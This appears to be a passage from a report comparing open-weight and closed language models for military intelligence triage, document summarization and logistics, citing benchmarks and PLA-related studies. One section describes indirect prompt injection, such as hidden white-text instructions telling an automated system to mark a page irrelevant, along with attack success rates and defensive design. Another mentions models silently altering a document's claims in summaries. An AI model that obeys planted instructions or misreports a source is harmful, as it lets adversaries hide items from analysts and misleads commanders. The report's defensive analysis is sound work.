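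The ten missed items take up no time, but they can do more harm because nobody reads them and notices the mistake. If one of them is the only report that engineers have moved bridging equipment to a river, the commander may not learn about the crossing until it begins. Several independent reports of an event give the system more chances to catch it. If it missed each report 10 percent of the time, and the errors were unrelated, it would miss all three reports of an event only once in 1,000 events. In practice the errors are often related, because a model that doesn't recognize a unit's nickname in one report won't recognize it in the next.

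Recall is also hard to measure. In the example with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the system rejects 9,811 items, including ten important ones. Checking 300 of the rejected items would probably find none of those ten. A unit can instead plant 100 items it knows are important. If the system flags 90 of them, its true recall for items like these is probably between 82 and 95 percent.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. In the example, F1 is 0.62 with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and 0.26 with a rate of 5 percent. F1 gives a missed item the same weight as a false alarm, though few intelligence desks would weight them equally.

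### ChatBIT and the "90 percent" claim

ChatBIT is the PLA-linked language model that has attracted the most attention in the West. Its six developers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University of China and two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that existing models made up too much information for direct use in military open-source intelligence. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had released in February 2023, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

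Zhang's team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built by other researchers on the same Meta model. On military questions, ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE for single words, 2.3 for word pairs and 1.6 for the longest shared sequence of words. Zhang and colleagues concluded that its answers were more accurate and reliable. But these scores only measure how much of the wording matches a reference answer, and fine-tuning on military dialogues could raise them by teaching the model how such answers are usually worded. The gains are also small, since 3.2 points on single words is about one more matching word in a 30-word reference answer.

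*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes two examples that ChatBIT's developers chose. In one, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. In the other, ChatBIT gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure for evaluating weapons. Two hand-picked examples can't show how often ChatBIT is right, and neither involves finding the important items in a large collection.

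Pomfret and Pang's Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) made ChatBIT famous. It reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. That figure almost certainly comes from Vicuna's publicity. *Vicuna* (2023), the LMSYS blog post that introduced the chatbot, claimed that it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS had GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna received 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 percent. LMSYS described this evaluation as "fun and non-scientific."

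GPT-4 therefore judged Vicuna's answers and was not the model Vicuna was compared with. Cheung's article, published the same day as the Reuters one, says that Vicuna had "allegedly" reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance and cites the LMSYS post. Reuters quoted Cheung and repeated the comparison without naming Vicuna. The 80 questions were general, so the figure does not measure performance in military intelligence, and nobody had measured ChatBIT itself against GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang also call the base model Llama 2, which Meta released only in July 2023.

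ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned it on 100,000 records, which is a normal number for fine-tuning. Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations. A common criticism is that ChatBIT's dataset is too small. Joelle Pineau, then a research executive at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in most models' training data, but that compares fine-tuning with a model's initial training. The better objection is that ChatBIT's published test doesn't measure accuracy.

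ChatBIT shows that PLA researchers thought a small American model was worth adapting 16 months after its release. According to Reuters, the paper did not specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

### What Recorded Future found

The broadest study of the PLA's use of generative AI for intelligence is *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), published by the American security company Recorded Future. It draws on PLA articles, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. Haver did not verify the technical claims in these sources and warned that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate. The findings below differ mainly in who vouches for them.

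| Finding | Basis | Vendor's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| TRS has supplied an OSINT model built on DeepSeek to PLA universities and "multiple defense departments" | TRS's annual report for 2024 | Yes |
| DataExa's Tianji model extracts and cross-checks intelligence, and serves over 70 kinds of military use | DataExa's website and press release | Yes |
| Tianji's intelligence chatbot uses ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model | The user interface in a DataExa video | Yes, though the video shows the interface |
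| A PLA or defense-industry buyer wanted a model to analyze internet data, answer questions and write reports | Procurement notice, April 2025 | No |
| PLA institutes designed systems to extract events and build event databases | Patent applications, 2024 | No, but these are the inventors' own claims |

TRS makes the most relevant claim because it names a product, an open model and military customers. TRS says it adopted a DeepSeek model as the base of its product line in April 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released V3, and added R1 later. If the date is right, the first version used a model well below the frontier. TRS also reports that its OSINT business earned 25 million renminbi ($3.4 million) in 2024 and gained 90 defense customers. Even if all the revenue came from those new customers, they paid only about $38,000 each on average, which looks more like the price of subscriptions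 or trials than of systems an army depends on.

The patent applications show that PLA researchers want to automate the steps of triage, though a patent does not require evidence that the system sorts well. In June 2024, the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute applied to patent a method for turning online reports about political and economic events into structured data. The National University of Defense Technology received a patent on event extraction in January 2025. Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's developers, was the lead inventor on a December 2024 application for a model that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. According to that application, general models lack the understanding that military OSINT requires.

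Such documents are easy to misread. In one tender, a state shipbuilding institute asked for tools with an "OpenAI interface" to prepare text for a scientific intelligence model. A local Chinese model could have met this requirement, since servers for open models commonly accept requests in OpenAI's format, but Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. The tender also required the tools to process at least 1,000 characters per second, but Haver mentions no required accuracy.

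Haver also found an August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, warning that language models could extract the main points of intelligence but could not replace current information, because their knowledge is limited to their training data. This limit matters less for triage than for answering questions from memory, since the model receives each article it sorts in its prompt. It can still fail to recognize a commander or militia that became important after its training.

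### Open and closed models at coding news

Political scientists have studied this kind of sorting for decades because they use it to turn news reports into databases of protests, threats and attacks. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, compared five open models running on a laptop with four commercial models running on their developers' servers. The comparison covered 34 tasks, most with 500 items each. The best commercial model for each task beat the best open model by an average of 0.015 F1. The gap was 0.005 on simple tasks and 0.05 on the most complex ones. Seven of the tasks resemble military triage.

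| Task | Categories | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a news article relevant to politics or conflict? | 2 | Qwen3 14B (open) | 0.739 |
| Type of American protest | 4 | Qwen3 14B (open) | 0.499 |
| Type of event in an international crisis | 5 | Gemma 4 26B (open) | 0.530 |
| Form of protest | 7 | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 0.965 |
| Type of terrorist attack | 9 | GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 0.617 |
| Type of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 0.693 |
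| What one actor did to another | 18 | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 0.654 |

Open models led on tasks with up to five categories and closed models led on those with seven or more, although many of the leads are too small to be certain. The comparison slightly favors the closed side because Hilbig grouped the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro with the server models and let GPT-5.5 reason before answering, which the laptop models could not do.

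Two very different systems could produce the relevance score of 0.739. Hilbig also reports Qwen3's accuracy and a correlation score for the 320 articles. If all its answers were usable, the three figures fit only two possibilities. Qwen3 either raised 34 false alarms and missed 2 relevant articles, or raised 2 false alarms and missed 34. With the same error rates on the 10,000-item stream, the first system would give the analyst about 45 hours of reading and miss 4 of the 100 important items. The second would give the analyst about 5 hours of reading and miss 40. A buyer therefore needs to see precision and recall separately, whether the model is open or closed.

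By Hilbig's timings, the fastest open model would sort 10,000 items on one laptop in about 100 minutes and the most accurate one in almost ten hours, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

#### Rules and training examples

Clear instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,033 examples in which one actor does something to another. A hunger strike against the security forces should be coded "threaten" when an activist announces it, "protest" when the activist carries it out, and "yield" when the activist ends it after negotiations. A military desk similarly has to distinguish a promise to send troops from their arrival.

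Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.457 F1 on the 15 categories. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average to 0.633. On the simpler choice between conflict and cooperation, the models scored 0.893 without this guidance and 0.914 with it. These small models are already good at the broad distinction, and analysts can improve their performance on the finer ones by writing better guidance.

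But the models applied the rules inconsistently. When He and colleagues listed the same categories in reverse order, 21 percent of the answers changed, so an apparent rise in threats from one month to the next could come from a change in the instructions. A military that keeps its own copy of a model can at least keep both the model and the instructions unchanged. Because He and colleagues did not test closed models, the result doesn't show whether those are more consistent.

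Training on past examples helps even more. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared how well nine models sorted 2,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types. Three had trained on about 170,000 earlier attacks that people had labeled, while the other six received only a list of the types.

| Model | Training on labeled attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT (110 million parameters) | Yes | 79.7% |
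| Confli-mBERT | Yes | 75.8% |
| ConflLlama (8 billion parameters) | Yes | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | No | 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | No | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | No | 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (open) | No | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | No | 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B (open) | No | 31.1% |

Among the models not trained for the task, the closed ones clearly did better than the open ones, although the three smallest open models were also much older. ConfliBERT beat them all, with less than 1% as many parameters as Qwen. Adapting the model behind Confli-mBERT cost Meher only $5 to $15 in computing. Part of the trained models' lead comes from learning the human coders' habits, such as when to label an attack "unknown," and an intelligence desk with its own habits would want a model that learns them.

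Rare events remain difficult even after training. For the least common attack types, which include hijackings, ConfliBERT found 53 percent of the cases, and 74 percent of its flags were correct. Confli-mBERT found 26 percent, and only 37 percent of its flags were correct, although its false-alarm rate was 0.3 percent. Rare events are often what an intelligence desk most wants to catch. A desk following a new war has no large archive of labeled reports, so it would have to start with a general model. Hilbig recommends first testing several such models on 100 to 300 hand-labeled items.

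Closed models did better in two other studies. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested models on identifying the angle from which news articles present an issue. Only Claude agreed substantially with the human coders, while Llama and gpt-oss produced too many false alarms. But Claude also did poorly where gpt-oss did, so its advantage was mainly on work that gpt-oss could already do fairly well. *Adaptive Schema-aware Event Extraction with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested the extraction of full event records. In one set of results, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 0.01 to 0.09 F1, though both models are now old.

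A stronger model also can't settle what a category should mean. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which uses conflict records from Nigeria and Cameroon, points out that classifying conflict events involves norms as well as language. People have to write the rules that determine whether the killing of armed villagers counts as a battle or an attack on civilians.

None of these coding studies compares the strongest open and closed models of late 2026. The results still suggest that for broad sorting, a military would gain more from labeled examples and clear rules than from a frontier model. Detailed coding without labeled examples would probably be somewhat less accurate with an open model than with the best closed ones.

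### False reports

An adversary who knows that a military monitors public sources can plant false material in them, which worries PLA researchers. In *The impact of multi-modal large language models*, Wu, Guo and Hou (2024) judged that models for images and sound were not yet ready for direct use in their field, and that such models' ability to generate content posed a great challenge to it. Haver describes a 2023 paper from the same institute that warned that competitors could use AI to fabricate technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. Haver advises Western agencies to expect China to do the same to them.

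A better language model offers limited protection against false reports, because a false report that a bridge has collapsed can be word for word the same as a true one. Evidence that the report is false has to come from other sources, such as a satellite image, the history of the account that posted it or a lack of local reporting. Handling duplicates carefully also helps, because if fifty accounts repeat an invented story and the system counts them as fifty sources, the story goes to the top of the analyst's list.

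The damage a fake does depends on how it is handled. An analyst who checks the original may lose only ten minutes. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, a Chinese article, warns that the limitations of ChatGPT-like models could have catastrophic consequences when the models feed into command systems.

The model can also add its own bias. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), a US government evaluation found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. Answering questions is different from sorting articles, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek would hide news unfavorable to China, but a Western military should still test for it. Haver sees a similar risk for the PLA, because its developers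 have an incentive to build models that follow the party line, and these could reinforce analysts' existing prejudices.

### Instructions hidden in the text

A language model receives its instructions and the article it has to sort as one stretch of text, so it can mistake part of the article for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this with what NIST, the American standards agency, calls agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection, which it describes as placing malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will process. A web page might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for automated systems to classify the page as irrelevant. A human reader would not see it. Unlike ordinary sorting errors, which are more or less accidental, this attack lets an adversary choose which item the analyst misses.

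Most published tests find open models more vulnerable to malicious instructions than closed ones. NIST reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American frontier models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often instructions hidden in documents worked.

| Model | Weights | Successful attacks |
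|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 10.7% |

The three open models are small and old, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights. GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, also failed more than half the time. A fair comparison would need an open model of about the same size and age as Claude Sonnet 5.

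General capability doesn't seem to protect a model from prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, and a model's family and training method mattered more than its capability. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4 percent of the time against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The success rates vary so much between these studies because the attacks and the definitions of success differ.

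Some closed models therefore do resist such attacks better today, but this probably comes more from training against the attacks than from frontier training itself. A state that does not train frontier models could try training an open model the same way, though none of these studies tested that. Open weights also help attackers, because anyone who learns which open model a military uses can download a copy and try thousands of hidden instructions on it before publishing one. Closed models offer only partial protection from this, because in the competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44 to 81 percent of the time.

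The system's design can limit the damage from any model. A triage model doesn't need to be able to open links, send messages or delete files. It only has to return a category and a record, and software can reject anything else. It should also process one item at a time, because an instruction hidden in one article could affect how the model sorts others in the same batch. This is slower, since Hilbig found that local models ran about 1.2 to 1.9 times faster when given ten items at once.

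A small classifier like ConfliBERT adds another check because it can only assign categories and does not follow written instructions. Misleading words can still fool it, but it processes a sentence ordering it to ignore an article like any other text. A desk could run it alongside the language model and send an analyst every item the two classify differently.

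## Summarizing documents

On a current test of long documents, the strongest open-weight models find and combine facts at least as accurately as the leading American closed models. Smaller open models do worse on very long files, partly because they can process less of the file at once. Both kinds leave out important facts more often than they invent false ones. Analysts can find invented facts by checking the summary, but they have to read the source to find omissions. How much time a summary saves therefore depends more on how much checking the job requires than on which model wrote it.

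### Two ways to summarize a long file

Suppose an analyst has 400 pages of interview transcripts and needs a two-page summary. The simplest method is to put the whole file into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The model can then connect a name on page 3 with a payment on page 390. If the file is too large for the window, the software has to leave part of it out. Even when everything fits, models often miss facts that appear only once or twice.

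*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 American civil rights cases, with files of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. It used a checklist of 26 kinds of information to compare the models' summaries with summaries by legal experts. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, but only 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on the three kinds of settlement information. Few of the cases had settled, and the terms usually appeared near the end of the file. A model would just as easily miss a delivery date that a suspect mentions once in months of small talk.

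The other method cuts the file into pieces, summarizes each one and merges the results. It works for files of any length, but the model summarizes each piece without seeing the rest, so it may leave out a license plate number on page 10 that becomes important on page 300. Every merge also rewrites the earlier summaries and can lose or distort details.

The order of merging matters too, as *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) explains for the related problem of combining retrieved passages. If software adds 64 pieces to a running summary one at a time, it may rewrite the first piece 63 times. If it instead merges them in pairs, then keeps merging the results in pairs until one summary remains, it rewrites each piece only six times. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of losing a given fact. The fact then has a 53 percent chance of surviving 63 rewrites (0.99^63)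 and a 94 percent chance of surviving six (0.99^6).

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) reports that merging summaries can also amplify invented statements. Ou and Lapata got better results from Meta's open Llama 3.1 models by supplying passages from the original document during merging.

Dou and colleagues tried a version of the piecewise method in which the model filled in the checklist as it went through the file. This version found 28 percentage points more of the experts' information than the summaries of the five best closed models, although a list has room for more facts than a summary. But wrong entries from early pieces stayed on the list, and the best score, from the open Qwen3-30B, was 38.8 out of 100. The same model, which is fairly small, scored 43.5 when it could search the file and open the relevant pages. GPT-4.1, a leading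 closed model from the same year, scored 46.9 with the whole file in its context window.

### Four kinds of error

Here is an invented intelligence report:

> A border guard saw about 40 trucks cross the Dorna bridge on Monday night. The guard had exaggerated the size of a convoy in March. A shopkeeper said the trucks may have been carrying bridging equipment. A satellite image from Tuesday showed 25 trucks at the rail yard and no armored vehicles. Cloud covered the northern half of the yard.

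A model might summarize it like this:

> About 40 trucks crossed the Dorna bridge on Monday night, carrying bridging equipment. A satellite image showed them at the rail yard on Tuesday, without armored vehicles. The unit plans to cross the river this week.

| Statement in the summary | Supported? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 trucks crossed the bridge on Monday night | Yes | – |
| They were carrying bridging equipment | No | Dropped qualifier ("possibly") |
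| The image showed the same trucks at the rail yard | No | Merged sources |
| The image showed no armored vehicles | Yes | – |
| The unit plans to cross the river this week | No | Invention |

The report supports two of the summary's five statements, or 40 percent. It contains six key facts: the crossing, the guard's record, the possible cargo, the 25 trucks, the lack of visible armor and the cloud. The summary keeps two of them, or 33 percent, and omits the guard's record and the cloud entirely.

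Deleting the three unsupported statements would raise the first score to 100 percent and leave the second at 33 percent. The summary would still mislead a commander, who would read that the image showed no armored vehicles without learning that cloud hid half the yard. Models can therefore score better on a test that counts only unsupported statements by writing less. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a length limit cut the rate of unfaithful output from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.0 to 5.6 percent. The paper acknowledges that a shorter text has fewer places for errors. But with the limit, the rate for Jais-70B, a model built for Arabic, rose from 15.7 to 18.2 percent.

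Tests can easily miss dropped qualifiers. Under the rating instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence may omit details or use broader terms if it keeps the original meaning. A strict rater would reject a summary that changed "possibly carrying bridging equipment" to "carrying bridging equipment", but a lenient one could treat "possibly" as an omitted detail. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) derived a 15-item checklist from professional disaster reports. No item covers uncertainty, so a model could turn every "possibly" into "is" without losing a point. The software that grouped similar kinds of information had scattered the hedged figures over several small groups, which never reached human review.

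A model may also silently change a document's claims in its summary when they contradict what it learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes these changes to alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe. An intelligence analyst needs the summary to report what the document says even when it is false, as when an enemy communiqué announces a victory that never happened.

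### Open and closed models on the same tests

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements, had models summarize more than 7,700 articles and counted the summaries that its detector flagged. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports similar rates from an AI judge guided by human-annotated examples. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) measures how many facts are kept in summaries of long illustrated documents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* tests models with questions about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

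| Test | Measure | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, 2025 | Summaries flagged as unsupported (lower is better) | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | Slightly higher (DeepSeek-V3.2 and others) |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | Unsupported output (lower is better) | 6.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9.8% (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
| *MMLDSum-LLM*, 2026 | Facts kept | 90% (GPT-5) | 85% (adapted Qwen3-VL 8B) |
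| Dou and colleagues, 2026 | Match with experts' checklist, out of 100 | 59.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 52.8 (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Correct answers | 86.3% or less (GPT, Claude and Gemini models) | At least 86.3% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Only the test in the last row covers the models of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came third on it, behind Kimi K3 with 88.7 percent and Step 5 Preview with 88.3 percent, both Chinese. No GPT, Claude or Gemini model on the leaderboard scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 69.3 percent, when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced an earlier version of the test. The tasks resemble staff work, such as tracking people and companies across legal documents or combining the positions in a government consultation. But answering a question is easier than writing a summary, because the question indicates which facts matter.

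Stronger models aren't reliably more faithful to their sources. Vectara's detector flagged 13.6 percent of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models at the time, about four times the rate for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10 percent. Reasoning models may add more conclusions of their own, which Vectara's instructions forbid. The planned river crossing in the example above is one such conclusion. The detector may also have flagged some summaries by mistake.

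Results on book-length texts are similar. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found GPT-4o the most faithful model but ranked the open Llama 3.1 405B ahead of Claude. It concluded that size alone doesn't reliably predict faithfulness.

An open model with 8 billion parameters kept 85 percent of the facts, but that figure deserves some caution because the model's developers also built the test. Still, apart from GPT-5, no closed model in the comparison kept more than 71 percent. But an AI judge preferred Claude Sonnet 4's summaries to the small model's, so a summary that a grader prefers may contain fewer of the facts.

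### Very long files and conflicting sources

In Dou and colleagues' results, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one roughly doubles as the files get longer. The last row below averages the two longest groups of cases.

| Length of the case file | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-20b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 62.7 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 61.8 | 58.7 | 3.1 |
| 128,000 tokens | 60.2 | 53.7 | 6.5 |
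| 256,000 and 512,000 tokens | 55.4 | 46.7 | 8.7 |

Much of the increase probably comes from differences in context window size. Gemini can take in a million tokens and gpt-oss-20b about 128,000, so for the longest cases the testers cut off the end of each document before giving it to the open model. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model with a limit of 200,000 tokens, also fell from 59.4 on the shortest cases to 50.3 on the longest. The six open models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest open models would do. Artificial Analysis tested those only on documents of up to 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. It is uncertain whether the largest open models keep up with closed models on files several times that long.

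There is less evidence on how well models summarize conflicting sources. Lawsuits contain many of them, but the checklist scores don't separate disputed facts from agreed ones. A summary that merges two witnesses' accounts into one can still match the experts on the filing date and the parties' names.

Kumar's study is closer to the work of an intelligence desk, which draws on many sources. Two open DeepSeek V4 models wrote daily situation reports on five disasters, each from up to 400 social media posts, and AI judges compared them with reports by humanitarian organizations. For Cyclone Idai, one judge gave the best set of machine reports 0.827 for completeness and the human reports 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other three judges scored the human reports higher.

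The machine reports covered the expected topics but lacked most of the official numbers. For the three main disasters, they contained 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day. At most a fifth of those official figures appeared in the posts. When Kumar checked 25 apparent matches by hand, only four were real. A stronger model could not have supplied numbers that were missing from its input. The machine reports also gave the issuing organization, date and authority less often than human-written reports did, and a commander needs these details to judge how far to trust a report.

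### Trials in government

The US Army's account of summarizing with T0 in 2022 and the Pentagon official's preference for ChatGPT as a writing tool are based on impressions rather than trials. The PLA unit that compared its small model with GPT-3.5 tested only descriptions of computer code, which are quite different from intelligence reports.

Praise from users would be weak evidence of quality even if there were more of it, because people can prefer reports that they grade no higher. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two experts graded conflict reports written for peacebuilding work. A Llama model's reports earned 64 percent of the points for relevance and completeness and a GPT model's earned 62 percent, but the experts preferred the GPT model's reports in 76 percent of cases.

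The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) similarly found no paper that measured whether analysts' decisions became faster or more accurate. It also describes a test in which models produced structured drafts, but none wrote an acceptable report on who was behind a complex cyberattack, a task that requires analysis as well as summarizing.

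A civilian regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), has published a proper but old trial. Amazon Web Services ran it for ASIC in January and February 2024, using Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the testers chose that model as the most promising of several and gave it five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model had to summarize the submissions' recommendations and any mentions of ASIC or more regulation, with page references.

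Five ASIC employees graded the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries got 61 of 75 points (81 percent) and the model's got 35 (47 percent). The employees found that the model's summaries left things out and included irrelevant and incorrect information. ASIC's chair told senators that the output was bland but not misleading, but Amazon's draft report said that some summaries contained misleading information.

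The gap is large, but the trial covered only five documents, and the testers spent just one week adjusting the model and its instructions. Llama 2 could process only about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, so a long submission would not have fit. gpt-oss-20b can process about 30 times as much. The trial shows that an open model released in 2023 was not good enough for this work, but it is weak evidence of how Kimi K3.1 Pro would perform. The assessors also thought that the summaries could create extra work because someone would have to check them against the originals, and this finding is more relevant today than the rest.

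### The time it takes to check

In the legal study, experts took one to four hours to write each summary. Suppose an analyst who reads 250 words a minute has to summarize a file of 30,000 words. Reading the file takes 120 minutes and writing the summary takes 45, for a total of 165 minutes. A model's summary of the same file contains 25 statements, and the analyst can check it in several ways.

| Procedure | Analyst's time | Time saved |
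|---|---|---|
| Read the file and write the summary by hand | 165 minutes | – |
| Check each statement against a cited sentence (1 minute each) | 25 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Search the file for the source of each statement (4 minutes each) | 100 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Read the whole file for omissions, then check each cited sentence | 145 minutes | 20 minutes |

Citations more than double the time that a summary saves the analyst. In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) present an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters that cites a source sentence for each claim. They report that it did significantly better than all the other open models they tested, including some with three times as many parameters. The analyst still has to compare the summary's wording with the source, because a summary can cite the right sentence but leave out a qualifier such as "possibly".

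Checking a summary for omissions takes up most of the time the summary saves. For a short report, a summary from any model saves no time if someone has to verify everything. Reading a 1,000-word text takes four minutes, while checking a summary with five cited statements takes five minutes.

A stronger model mostly reduces the number of corrections. If 10 percent of a weaker model's statements are wrong and 4 percent of a stronger model's, an analyst checking a 25-statement summary corrects an average of 2.5 statements with the weaker model and one with the stronger. At three minutes per correction, the stronger model saves 4.5 minutes. Checking still takes 25 minutes because the analyst doesn't know in advance which statements are wrong. Fewer errors could also make people careless, since someone who has found nothing wrong in 20 summaries may only skim the next one.

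Checking would take less work only if a model were reliable enough for the office to verify a sample of its summaries and trust the rest. The published error rates are too high for that when a decision depends on the summary. Even at the best rate on Vectara's test, about three summaries in every hundred would be flawed. Detection software could help an office decide which summaries to check first, but it would miss some errors and does not check for omissions.

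Many summaries will never get a full check, because analysts use them to decide which of fifty files to read. A model that keeps more of the important facts is most valuable here. But an office can also reduce omissions without a stronger model by having the software go through every file with a fixed list of questions, such as which dates, places and weapons the documents mention, who reported each fact and how certain the source was. The piecewise checklist in the legal study found far more of the experts' information than the closed models' summaries did, but it also produced more false entries. A military that runs an open model on its own servers can repeat this for every file without paying a developer for each request.

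## Logistics planning

Language models can help logistics staff with two kinds of work. The first is working with text, such as reading supply requests, looking up stocks and drafting the supply annex of an order. The second is the mathematical problem of deciding how much of each item to move, and from where to where. The model only has to write this problem down, because conventional software called a solver can then find the best plan. In a large civilian test, the leading open-weight models wrote such problems about as accurately as two of the three closed models tested. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer than half as many errors. The best-known military tests mostly concern tactical decisions, and only some of their findings apply to supply.

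### Requests, stocks and annexes

A language model can turn a battalion's supply message into a record with an item, a quantity, a place and a deadline. One such message might read "Need 5,000 gallons of diesel at the new site by 0600 Thursday, 2,000 of it for the attached engineers." The model might wrongly add the two figures and request 7,000 gallons, but a clerk who compares the record with the message will see the error in a few seconds.

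The model looks up stocks by translating a question into a database query, and the database does the counting. It drafts the supply annex by putting the figures from the approved plan into the standard format. Open models already do similar extraction and drafting fairly well, and the texts are short enough to check in full.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports Microsoft Copilot's answers to questions about military uses. For logistics, Copilot first suggested supply chain optimization and route planning. When asked what a language model could do without other software, it listed only analyzing text, answering questions and writing documents. Copilot's answers are weak evidence of what language models can do, but the paper also concludes that logistics would require connecting the model to other tools.

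### A small transport problem

Two depots, North and South, supply three units. North has 80 tons but is under orders to keep 20 in reserve, so it can send 60. The table shows how many liters of fuel it takes to deliver one ton.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 3 | 5 | 60 tons |
| South | 6 | 5 | 6 | 50 tons |
| Needs | 30 tons | 40 tons | 30 tons | |

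Let *x*(NA) be the number of tons that go from North to Unit A, and so on for the other five routes. The task is to minimize the total fuel, which is the sum of cost times quantity:

2*x*(NA) + 3*x*(NB) + 5*x*(NC) + 6*x*(SA) + 5*x*(SB) + 6*x*(SC)

The plan has to satisfy these constraints:

- North's limit: *x*(NA) + *x*(NB) + *x*(NC) ≤ 60
- South's limit: *x*(SA) + *x*(SB) + *x*(SC) ≤ 50
- Unit A's needs: *x*(NA) + *x*(SA) ≥ 30
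- Unit B's needs: *x*(NB) + *x*(SB) ≥ 40
- Unit C's needs: *x*(NC) + *x*(SC) ≥ 30
- No quantity is below zero.

This example is small enough to solve by hand. Deliveries from North use less fuel for every unit, and supplying everyone from there would take 330 liters. But North can send only 60 of the 100 tons, so 40 have to come from South. Each ton switched to South adds four liters for Unit A, two for Unit B and one for Unit C. Fuel use is lowest when South supplies all 30 tons for Unit C and ten of the tons for Unit B, which adds 50 liters. North then sends 30 tons each to Units A and B, and the trucks burn 380 liters in total.

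With 20 depots and 200 units, there would be 4,000 quantities to choose. A solver can quickly handle a transport problem of that size and prove that no cheaper plan exists. A language model working out the plan in its own text could make an arithmetic mistake at any step and would have no such proof. *OPT-Engine* (2026) describes combining the two as the current leading approach. The model turns a description into variables, an objective and constraints, and a solver does the calculation.

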